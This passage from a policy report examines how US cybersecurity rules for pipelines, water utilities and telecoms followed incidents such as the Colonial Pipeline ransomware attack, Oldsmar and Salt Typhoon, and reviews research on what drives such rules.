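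4. **Did practice change?** Probably, given the gap between mandatory and voluntary measures in the 2013 survey. But a rule does not guarantee security. In 2008 government auditors found serious weaknesses at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied power to 8.7 million people and was already subject to federal computer security rules.
5. **Did the rule last?** It has survived four changes of president and become stricter. NERC has permanent staff and a budget that comes from charges on electricity users, as Downs would expect of a programme that survives. Utilities can also usually recover the cost of compliance through the prices regulators let them charge, so they have less reason to fight the rules than a company that must pay out of its profits.

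## Colonial Pipeline and the rules of 2021 and 2022

American fuel pipelines got their first binding cybersecurity rule 19 days after criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company in May 2021, whereas the grid's security standards became binding more than four years after the 2003 blackout. The pipelines' regulator already had the legal power to issue binding rules, but for most of two decades it had only advised pipeline companies.

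### The attack

Colonial's pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries and supplies almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The attackers used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. They got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using but that still worked. Chief executive Joseph Blount admitted to senators that the account had no second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, so a stolen password was enough (Dark Reading's *Colonial Pipeline CEO*).

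An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. About an hour later workers began closing the pipeline, and within 15 minutes they had stopped all 5,500 miles of it, according to Blount (2021), in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security*. The ransomware had hit the business network, and investigators found no sign that it had reached the control systems. Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution because it did not know how far the intruders had got. (CNN reported that the company had also worried about being unable to bill its customers.)

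Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in bitcoin the next day. The decryption key it received worked slowly, and the company relied largely on its own backups. *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (Tucker and Fox, 2021) reports that the Justice Department recovered most of the payment a month later. The recovered bitcoin was worth only about $2.3 million because its price had fallen. Blount told senators that he had feared far worse consequences if he had not closed the pipeline and paid (Fortune, 2021).

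The pipeline restarted on the evening of 12 May, and supplies took several more days to return to normal. Meanwhile, drivers worried about shortages filled their tanks, which caused more stations to run out. A federal safety agency warned people not to put gasoline in plastic bags, and the average price of gasoline passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014.

### Why this attack led to rules

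The Colonial attack was technically trivial compared with Stuxnet, since the attackers logged in with a password and never touched a controller. But Colonial announced its shutdown within a day, and millions of Americans could see the result at their local gas stations, while Stuxnet's damage was in Iran and took experts months to explain. The Colonial attack met every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

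Earlier attacks on pipelines had drawn less attention. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese state hackers targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators and broke into at least 13 of them. The US government did not formally blame China or publish those numbers until July 2021. In February 2020 it reported that ransomware had spread from a gas compression facility's office network to its control network, and that the operator had shut down for about two days. Neither case led to a binding rule, although in each the attackers either got closer to the machinery than Colonial's did or were more capable. Because these cases involved the same industry and regulator as the Colonial attack, they are better evidence than Stuxnet that visible disruption explains why binding rules followed that attack.

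### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until 2021 its guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary. It did not track how many companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in July 2021 that the guidelines also left out important protective measures.

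TSA could have required more, since it had held regulatory authority over pipeline security for two decades, according to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, Congress had also given TSA's administrator the power to issue a security directive without publishing a draft or taking comments if transportation security requires immediate action. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from seven departments and agencies ratifies it.

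TSA issued the first directive on 26 May 2021. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. They also had to compare their security with TSA's guidelines and plan how to fix any gaps. A second directive, issued on 19 July, required specific protective measures, a plan for keeping the pipeline running during an attack, and a yearly outside review of the network's design, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). The board ratified both directives that summer.

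The speed had a cost. TSA had prescribed particular measures for companies with very different equipment, and operators objected that some did not suit control systems. TSA officials later acknowledged mistakes in the first directives, according to The Record. In July 2022 the agency rewrote the second directive around results, as TSA (2022) announced. The new version told operators what they had to achieve:

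- Separate IT from OT well enough that either can keep working safely if an attacker gets into the other.
- Keep unauthorised people out of critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously and detect attacks.
- Patch them in an order based on risk.

Each operator proposes a plan for doing this and must follow it once TSA approves it. Lieberman and Collins had proposed something close to this in 2010 for the most important systems in every industry. The first requirement also addresses the reason Colonial shut down. A company that can show its control network is separate, and can see that nobody has entered it, has much less reason to stop the fuel because of an attack on its office network.

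TSA also extended the reporting deadline from 12 to 24 hours, the limit it had set for railways and aviation, according to the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024). The pipeline attack had led to rules for railways as well, with TSA issuing similar directives for freight and passenger lines in December 2021.

Colonial's influence on this rule is easier to establish than Stuxnet's influence on any rule. TSA had held the power for years without using it this way, but it acted within three weeks of the attack and cited the attack as the reason in its official notice. Kingdon's account still applies, but the solution already available was a legal power and a set of guidelines, not a detailed draft. That may be why TSA had to rewrite the rule a year later.

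### Order 14028 and SolarWinds

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline, but officials had been preparing the order for months because of SolarWinds, the Russian espionage campaign that also prompted the grid's monitoring standard. About 18,000 customers had installed a tainted update to SolarWinds software, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government learned of the campaign in December 2020 because the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own network and shared what it found.

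The order dealt mainly with the government's own computers. It gave civilian agencies 180 days to adopt encryption and a second login factor, which Colonial's old account had lacked. It called for contract terms requiring the government's technology suppliers to report incidents, and directed NIST to write guidance on developing software securely. It also set up a board to investigate major incidents, but the Trump administration disbanded the board in January 2025.

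Like Obama's order of 2013, this order could not create new duties for private pipeline companies. It relied on the government's power as a customer, which can improve products that everyone uses but cannot make a fuel company close a forgotten account. The Colonial attack gave the order publicity and probably helped its reception, but it cannot explain most of the order's contents.

### The reporting law of 2022

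SolarWinds and Colonial also exposed a gap in what the government knew. FireEye had no general legal duty to report its discovery, and most infrastructure companies did not have to report attacks. Congress had considered a reporting requirement since at least 2010, when S. 3480 included one. Lawmakers tried and failed to add a version to the annual defence bill in 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure. Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March, as part of a large spending law.

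SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the Act to all three events. It is hard to tell how much Colonial contributed. The European Commission had proposed stricter reporting deadlines in December 2020, five months before the attack, so the idea was already gaining support. But the Act sets a separate deadline for reporting ransom payments, and Colonial had recently given Congress a very public example of such a payment.

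The Act requires companies in critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a company does not report, CISA can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the attorney general. The Act does not require companies to improve their security. Congress left CISA to decide by regulation which companies and incidents the Act covers, so the duties do not begin until CISA finishes that regulation.

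CISA published its draft rule in April 2024. It would cover about 316,000 organisations, and the Congressional Research Service reports an estimated cost to industry of $1.4 billion over 11 years. That averages about $400 a year for each organisation, although those with incidents to report would pay far more than the rest.

Companies complained more about duplicate reports than about the cost of a single one. A pipeline terminal at a port might have to tell the Coast Guard "without delay", meet TSA's 24-hour limit and then report to CISA within 72 hours, and each agency would define an incident differently. The draft would excuse a company that already sends another agency a substantially similar report, but critics thought CISA had set the standard so high that few existing reports would qualify. Industry groups also worried that hackers could steal the reports. The Congressional Research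 Service replies that filing a report does not change a company's risk. That reasoning seems incomplete, since a stolen report might describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed.

Congress had set a deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. In August 2025 the government postponed it to May 2026 in its regulatory agenda (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). CISA planned public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in DHS funding stopped them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). CISA held them in June instead and aimed to finish the rule by September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident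 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

Staff losses may have contributed to the delay. At the July 2025 hearing on Stuxnet, Democrat Eric Swalwell said CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, and his colleague Bennie Thompson accused the agency of stalling on the Act (House Committee on Homeland Security). The Trump administration has also ordered agencies to reduce regulation, and its March 2026 cybersecurity strategy called for aligning this rule with industry's preferences. The final rule may therefore cover fewer companies than the draft.

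Federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and so must the pipeline and railway operators covered by TSA's directives. Mascellino overlooks these operators in writing that only the agencies must report for now. For most other infrastructure companies, reporting to CISA is still voluntary more than four and a half years after Congress voted to make it compulsory.

### The permanent pipeline rule

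TSA's directives are emergency measures that expire after about a year, so the agency has had to keep renewing them. In 2022 it asked for ideas for a permanent regulation, and it published a draft on 7 November 2024, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

The draft would cover about 293 operators: 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. Bus companies would only have to report incidents. The others would compare their security each year with a target based on the NIST framework, and would need TSA's approval for their plans to reach it. Unlike NIST, TSA would prescribe the outcomes. Pipelines would also have to appoint a physical security coordinator and report serious physical threats, as railways already must, according to TSA (2024).

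TSA's proposed rule would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $730,000 a year for the average operator. That is roughly 1,800 times the average under CISA's draft, because TSA would require companies to protect their systems as well as report attacks. The Record reported that railway and gas industry leaders complained that TSA was repeating other regulators' requirements. TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026.

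The Coast Guard did finish a cybersecurity rule, which covers ports, American ships and offshore facilities. It published the rule on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The Congressional Research Service says Colonial accelerated regulation across several agencies, including the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard had an easier task because it was adding duties for companies that already needed its approval for their security plans.

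| Rule | Who it covers | Deadline to report an incident | Requires security measures? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA pipeline directives | Pipelines that TSA designates as critical | 24 hours | Yes | In force since 2021 through renewals |
| TSA permanent rule | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | 24 hours | Yes, except for bus companies | Draft from 2024, not final in June 2026 |
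| CISA rule under the 2022 Act | About 316,000 organisations | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | No | Under White House review in November 2026 |
| Coast Guard rule | Ports, American ships and offshore facilities | "Without delay" | Yes | In force since July 2025, with some duties starting by July 2027 |

### Whether pipelines became more secure

The best evidence is an audit that DHS's inspector general published in September 2023. It concluded that the directives should strengthen pipelines if companies carried them out, but that several critical operators had failed to meet one or more requirements of the second directive. TSA had sent warning notices, but it had no formal tracking system and so could not easily identify which requirements remained unmet. It also had not followed up on operators' own assessments of whether their defences worked. The inspector general recommended a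 tracking system, follow-up inspections and a permanent rule, according to HSToday. TSA agreed and aimed to publish the final rule by September 2024, but it had not published even a draft by then.

In January 2024 the GAO reported that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. It asked DHS to find out how widely transport companies had adopted those practices. DHS had not done so by November 2024, according to Tina Won Sherman's *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed* (2024). The agencies had fully carried out only one of the GAO's six recommendations on transport cybersecurity.

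These audits mostly describe TSA's supervision. Operators may have improved more than TSA could document, since they had to appoint coordinators, write plans and submit them for approval, none of which was required before. But nobody has published measurements of pipeline security before and after the directives, and TSA did not keep the records needed to produce them.

### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, within a day, and among people with no interest in computer security. Blount was answering senators' questions a month after the attack.
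2. **Did officials act?** Yes. TSA issued two directives in under 11 weeks. Order 14028 came even sooner, but mainly because of SolarWinds.
3. **Did a binding rule follow?** For pipelines, yes, and faster than in any earlier case here. The 2022 Act is also binding law, but it cannot require a report from anyone until CISA's rule takes effect.
4. **Did practice change?** Probably, since operators now need approved security plans. The audits give no measure of how much safer pipelines became, and they show that some operators fell short.
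5. **Did the rule last?** So far. TSA renewed the second directive in May 2025, under the new administration (Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025)), and described it as mandatory in a January 2026 filing (TSA (2026)). In June 2026, five years after the attack, the Congressional Research Service still described pipeline operators as subject to TSA's directives. That meets the test for a lasting rule, but only just, because a future administration could end the directives by declining to renew them.

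## Rules withdrawn after attacks on water and telecoms

TSA's pipeline directives have survived a change of government, but security measures from two other federal agencies lasted less than a year. After alarming incidents, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to impose security duties on waterworks, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to impose them on telephone and internet companies.

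### Oldsmar

CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* describes what staff at the plant, in a small city near Tampa, reported on 5 February 2021. At about 8 a.m. an employee saw someone log in remotely, and ignored it because colleagues often logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m. an employee watched the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,000, then changed it back. Waterworks use a little lye to control acidity, but that much would be dangerous.

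The following Monday, the county sheriff told a press conference that the Oldsmar incident looked like the work of "a bad actor", though officials added that other safeguards would have prevented any real harm. Three days later, the federal advisory *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (CISA, 2021) stated as fact that unidentified attackers had got into the plant's control system. For the next two years, politicians and officials brought up Oldsmar at almost every congressional hearing on cybersecurity.

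In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager at the time, called the incident a "non-event" that had lasted two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports him as saying that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then told his superiors. WaterISAC, the water industry's clearing house for threat information, had raised the possibility of human error early on, suggesting that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 and failed to delete the trailing zeros.

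Braithwaite also said the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside. The FBI told CyberScoop only that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. As a former city manager, Braithwaite has some reason to play down an embarrassing episode, but he had also stood beside the sheriff at the original press conference. An operator's mistake now looks at least as likely as an attack. Either way, the plant was an easy target because it still ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting a year earlier.

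### The EPA memorandum

Also in March 2023, EPA announced new cybersecurity requirements for waterworks, and Radhika Fox, the head of its water office, mentioned Oldsmar on the call with reporters. State inspectors already visit drinking water utilities every three years for a "sanitary survey" of things such as the water source, treatment and pumps. In a memorandum of 3 March, EPA told the states that existing regulations also required them to evaluate the security of a utility's OT, either during the survey or through an equivalent process. If an inspector found a serious weakness, the state was supposed to make the utility fix it.

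EPA presented this as an interpretation of an old regulation, so it skipped the usual step of publishing a draft for comment. TSA had skipped that step for pipelines too, but Congress had explicitly authorized TSA to do so.

On 25 January, before the memorandum came out, the national water associations wrote to EPA's administrator asking the agency to drop it, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). They thought it would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states. In April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that EPA lacked the authority (CyberMaterial). The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined the challenge. AWWA (2023) said that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job".

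The associations' concern about small operators was reasonable. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many have no IT staff. State inspectors mostly know about water, so they would have needed training or outside help to assess a network's security. But small operators are the least likely to improve their security voluntarily.

A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and EPA rescinded it on 11 October. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) gives the litigation as the reason. The court never decided whether EPA had interpreted its own regulations correctly.

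### Aliquippa

Six weeks later, on 25 November 2023, hackers took over a controller belonging to the water authority of Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania. The controller was at a booster station that regulates water pressure for two townships. An alarm went off immediately, and the authority knew of no risk to the drinking water, according to CBS News' *Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa hacked by Iranian-backed cyber group* (2023).

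There was much less doubt about this intrusion than about Oldsmar. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers had been claiming attacks on water systems, and American and Israeli authorities linked it to Iran. The hackers had picked the device because it was made in Israel, and had hit victims in several states (WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers* (2023)). Hackers tied to the country that Stuxnet had attacked were now breaking into PLCs in the United States. Their attacks were far less sophisticated than Stuxnet, and federal agencies blamed poor passwords and controllers exposed to the internet.

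An inspector with a short checklist could have found both problems, but EPA's withdrawal of the rule probably didn't cause the breach. States survey each utility every three years, so even if no one had sued, they would have reached only about a quarter of their utilities between March and late November.

### What replaced the memorandum

EPA had no specific replacement ready when it withdrew the memorandum, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Withdraws Interpretive Memorandum on PWS Cybersecurity* (2023). The agency encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily and offered utilities risk assessments, training and funding. It did not reinstate the requirement after the attack on Aliquippa's water utility.

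The main federal requirement still in place comes from a 2018 law that predates Oldsmar. It requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to write an emergency plan. They must certify to EPA every five years that they have done so, but the law doesn't require them to fix the weaknesses they find. In May 2024 EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the law's basic requirements. Those systems may not have been typical, but the figure suggests that even a modest legal duty has little effect if nobody checks compliance.

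AWWA has backed a different form of regulation, a water version of NERC in which the industry would draft binding standards for EPA to approve. Representative Rick Crawford introduced a bill to set up such a body in 2024 and again in 2025.

### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's ruling

In September 2024 the press revealed that a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had been spying inside American telephone and internet companies. The group had broken into at least eight companies, or nine according to TV Technology's *Incoming FCC Chair Carr Blasts Agency’s Response to Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*. It had reached the systems carriers use to handle government wiretap requests, according to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025). This access could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the United States was watching.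 Much of the intrusion was avoidable, because the hackers used publicly known flaws that carriers had not fixed.

The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, circulated a draft response on 5 December. The commission adopted it on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. The FCC based the response on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" has lawful authorisation. The FCC reasoned that this gives carriers a duty to keep everyone else out, including hackers. It said a carrier would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring a second login factor and patching known flaws.

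This ruling took effect immediately. At the same time, the FCC approved a draft regulation that would have required a much wider group, including radio stations and satellite companies, to write and follow security plans.

### The reversal

Three trade associations, whose members include the biggest American carriers, asked the FCC in February 2025 to rescind the ruling. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, had since become chairman. On 20 November the commission voted two to one to rescind the ruling and drop the draft regulation (USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025)).

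The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) sets out the majority's legal case. Section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, where it routes calls, while the January ruling covered the whole network. Courts generally take "interception" to mean capturing a message as it travels, but password rules also protect stored data. The FCC can enforce rules it writes under the 1994 act, but only a court can enforce the act itself. The January commission had written no such rules, so the new majority thought the FCC had nothing to enforce. The American Action Forum had likewise described the ruling as an interpretation of existing law, not a binding rule.

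The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it was vague about which weaknesses to fix first and applied equally to carriers of every size. Carr said officials had told him in January that the ruling would discourage companies from cooperating. The commission preferred carriers to act voluntarily, and listed steps they had taken since the attacks, including faster patching, tighter access controls and more sharing of threat information.

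Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, called this "a hope and a dream". She read section 105 as creating a duty to secure networks, and said the FCC was abandoning its only meaningful response to the attack. If the problem was the lack of public comment, she argued, the commission could have asked for comments and written a better rule. She had proposed this, but her colleagues declined. She also pointed out that the majority approvingly cited existing security requirements in other areas. The FCC itself had imposed some on undersea cables that August.

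The majority has the better argument about what "switching premises" means in the text of the act. The January commission replied that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if an intruder can reach it through the company's office computers. That is true, and it is why TSA makes pipeline operators separate their networks. It is a good reason to have a broad rule, but it doesn't show that Congress authorised one. The January ruling would also have been hard to defend in court, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

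Gomez is more convincing on what should have come next. Both sides accepted that the FCC could write some rules under the 1994 act, so the legal flaws alone don't explain why it wrote none. The evidence for the voluntary alternative is also thin, coming mainly from a letter the trade associations' lawyers sent on 16 October 2025. The lawyers attributed these steps to "some" providers, "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The FCC set no targets and gave the public no way to check how many carriers had taken each step.

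### The review board

A public investigation that had already begun might have supplied some of the missing evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which DHS set up in February 2022 under Biden's Executive Order 14028, brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents, roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. The best known of its three reports, published in 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul.

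The board was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration took office. On 20 January 2025 DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. No law required DHS to keep the board, and the board could not compel testimony. Congress had not acted on the Biden administration's request to make it permanent and give it subpoena power. Some critics had questioned whether members who worked for technology companies could fairly investigate their competitors.

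DHS later abolished a council where companies and agencies discussed infrastructure security. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said abolishing it had devastated the private sector's ability to collaborate on cyber threats. His description is partisan, but it is awkward for an administration that was offering collaboration as the alternative to regulation.

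### The information-sharing law

Carriers' promise to share more information had a similar problem, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had lapsed when the trade associations sent their October letter. The act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat data with each other or the government. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise against sharing.

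Congress had set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire on 30 September 2025 because of concerns about the powers it granted, according to Lawfare (2025). At the House's Stuxnet hearing that July, the Republican chairman and the subcommittee's senior Democrat both urged renewal, but the law expired ten weeks later and stayed lapsed for six weeks. It lapsed again from the end of January 2026 until early February (CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026)) and has since depended on short extensions.

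The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint was mostly about past work by the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

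The Trump administration and business groups wanted a simple renewal of the information-sharing law. On 1 November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress for ten more years, arguing that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders must share information sooner (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The US Chamber of Commerce, which had helped defeat the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, was one of the signatories. The House's version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not.

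On 8 December 2026, three days before the law was due to expire, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend it again and fund the government until 19 March 2027. The law's longer-term prospects have improved because Democrats won the Senate, so Paul will lose the chair. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to succeed Paul.

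The lapses may have done less damage than supporters feared. Michael Daniel, who runs an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies that already had sharing arrangements apparently kept using them, perhaps because they expected Congress to restore the protection.

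### Why these measures were fragile

| Measure | Legal basis | What ended or interrupted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA memorandum | New reading of existing inspection rules | Lawsuit by three states, joined by water associations | Four months before the court suspended it |
| FCC ruling | New reading of a 1994 wiretap law | Vote by a new majority | Ten months |
| Review board | Executive order | Decision by DHS on the new president's first day | Almost three years |
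| Information-sharing law | Statute with an expiry date | Congress failed to renew it in time | Almost ten years before the first lapse |

The change of government explains only part of this pattern. It ended the FCC ruling and the review board, but EPA withdrew its memorandum under the same president who had approved it, and the Trump administration kept TSA's pipeline directives. Cost to small operators helps explain the withdrawal for water, but it is a weaker explanation for telecoms, where associations representing some of the country's richest companies led the opposition.

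EPA and the FCC both faced organised opponents with a plausible legal argument. Each agency had stretched a law written for another purpose, so its opponents could hope to get rid of the requirement altogether. Pipeline operators complained too, but TSA's emergency powers gave them less to attack in court. The FCC's ruling was also easy to undo because the commission had adopted it without public comment, and the next majority could rescind it the same way.

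These incidents were also less visible than Colonial's shutdown. Nobody in Oldsmar or Aliquippa went without water, and Salt Typhoon's victims could still make calls. Few voters would notice if a ruling on how carriers manage their passwords were withdrawn, whereas an official who let the pipeline rules lapse would risk being blamed for the next fuel shortage.

### The five questions

1. **Did attention rise?** Yes, in both industries. Oldsmar made headlines around the world, whether or not anyone had attacked it. Salt Typhoon alarmed Washington more than the public.
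2. **Did officials act?** Yes, but at different speeds. The FCC adopted its ruling less than four months after the first press reports. EPA took two years after Oldsmar, by which time the story was coming apart.
3. **Did a binding rule follow?** Only briefly for water, where EPA told states they had to carry out the reviews. The FCC's ruling claimed to state a legal duty, but it is doubtful that the commission could have fined anyone for ignoring it.
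4. **Did practice change?** EPA's memorandum was in force too briefly to do much. Some carriers did improve their security after Salt Typhoon, by their own account, but they also had commercial reasons to, and nobody has published an independent count.
5. **Did the rule last?** No. EPA and the FCC are still there, so the withdrawn rules alone don't refute Downs or Baumgartner and Jones. The review board is a clearer counterexample, since DHS abolished it outright, but it had no law behind it and little staff of its own.

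## What studies of many incidents have found

Stuxnet, the 2003 blackout and the Colonial attack are famous partly because of the arguments and rules that followed them. Cases like these can show how an incident leads to a rule, but not how often that happens. To find broader patterns, researchers have studied federal policies, interviews, news coverage and state laws.

### The selection problem

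A study that starts from existing rules can overstate how often incidents lead to them. Suppose 20 salient incidents happen in a decade, and 4 of them lead to binding rules. A researcher who starts from the incidents finds that 20 percent led to rules. One who starts from the 4 rules finds an incident behind each, and may conclude that incidents reliably produce rules, because the sample leaves out the 16 incidents that produced none.

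The same mistake can distort conclusions about why some incidents lead to rules. Suppose a draft rule was ready before all four successes, as Kingdon would predict. To tell whether the draft mattered, we need to know how many of the 16 failures had one too. The table shows two possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| Failures that had a draft | Success rate with a draft | Success rate without a draft |
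|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 4 of 5 (80 percent) | 0 of 15 |
| 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 (25 percent) | 0 of 4 |

In the first row, a draft makes an enormous difference. In the second, most incidents with a draft still fail to produce a rule, and the pattern could easily be luck. If drafts had no effect, all four rules would still come from incidents with drafts about 38 percent of the time. Someone who studies only the four rules can't tell which row they came from.

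### Alarm and federal policy

In *Explaining Policy Change in Governing Digital Technology Risks*, Sivan-Sevilla (2019) asked whether the most alarming descriptions of cyber threats led to the strictest federal requirements. The study covered 30 federal cybersecurity policies from 1996 to 2018, including 11 statutes and 7 executive orders and directives. Sivan-Sevilla picked out 463 key sentences and sorted them into ten categories, some for how officials described the danger and others for what they did about it, such as creating new bodies, sharing information or enforcing standards.

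Officials used alarming language about critical infrastructure. In 1997 a presidential commission wrote of unprecedented national risks, although it found no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple the country's infrastructure. A 2003 policy compared the possible consequences to those of weapons of mass destruction. Yet the government mostly left owners to protect themselves and offered to share information with them. A 1998 presidential directive made market incentives the first choice and reserved regulation for a serious market failure.

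Health and financial companies got stricter treatment, although officials described the danger in those sectors as a loss of privacy. These companies had to take preventive measures and disclose breaches, and they faced fines. For most other businesses, the federal government relied on voluntary codes and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could act against companies that broke their own promises about data security.

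Sivan-Sevilla concludes that early institutional choices explain these differences better than alarm does. Health and finance already had powerful regulators, who extended their usual methods to computers. Responsibility for infrastructure was split among many agencies, and officials found it hard to abandon the partnership with owners they had chosen in the late 1990s. Infrastructure policy changed markedly only twice, after 11 September 2001 and in 2013, when Obama issued his executive order, and Sivan-Sevilla does not identify the discovery of Stuxnet as a turning point.

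This is useful evidence against the idea that frightening officials is enough. But the sample contains only documents the government issued, so it leaves out the failed bills of 2010 and 2012, which came much closer to breaking with voluntary partnership than any of the infrastructure policies did. The analysis also treats infrastructure as one group, even though the grid and nuclear power had binding rules before Stuxnet became public.

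State cybersecurity lawmaking does not simply follow harm, according to *Why more cybersecurity laws have not meant lower cyber losses*, by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation. The foundation counted 2,724 state cybersecurity bills introduced between 2016 and 2024. Virginia and Maryland enacted the most over roughly the past decade, ahead of Florida, California and Texas, which had the largest reported losses in 2023. Virginia and Maryland have many federal agencies and security contractors, which may explain their interest in such laws. Many of the state laws also deal with government networks or infrastructure, whereas fraud causes much of the reported loss.

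### When partnerships work

Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, tried to explain why cooperation between government and infrastructure owners works better in some industries than in others. They used public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. The two main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to a company's operations and the regulatory pressure the company faced. Competition within the industry also mattered. Agencies did better if they had a long relationship with their industry, understood cybersecurity and had resources to offer.

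The grid fits this account fairly well, since its owners were used to working with FERC and faced fines. Drinking water fits as the opposite case, because EPA had to rely on state inspectors who knew little about network security. The finding about regulatory pressure is also relevant to the FCC's 2025 decision to replace its ruling with voluntary commitments. If cooperation works partly because companies expect regulation, withdrawing the regulation may weaken the cooperation.

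Participants in a partnership may not be the best judges of whether it works, and interviews can't easily show how secure a network is. Atkins and Lawson studied arrangements that already existed, so their results are better evidence of what makes a policy succeed than of whether an incident will produce one.

*Cybersecurity policy and the Trump administration* (Shively, 2021) uses government documents and press reports to examine two important periods in the first Trump administration. The administration adopted the ambitious new idea of "defending forward", which meant disrupting hackers at the source instead of waiting for an attack. But officials still fitted threats into the categories and priorities they had inherited. Shively reads this as support for Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, which predicts that policy will be stable most of the time. The support is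 modest, because many other theories would also predict stability over a single presidency.

### Whether events widen a debate

Antoine tested an earlier step, whether events lead to public debate, on a subject that normally interests few people. Antoine collected 2,100 news articles about 20 privacy standards and guidelines from four organisations that write technical rules for the internet. The articles covered the period from five years before each policy was adopted to ten years after. For each policy and year, Antoine measured the policy's share of news coverage and the number and variety of organisations that the articles mentioned.

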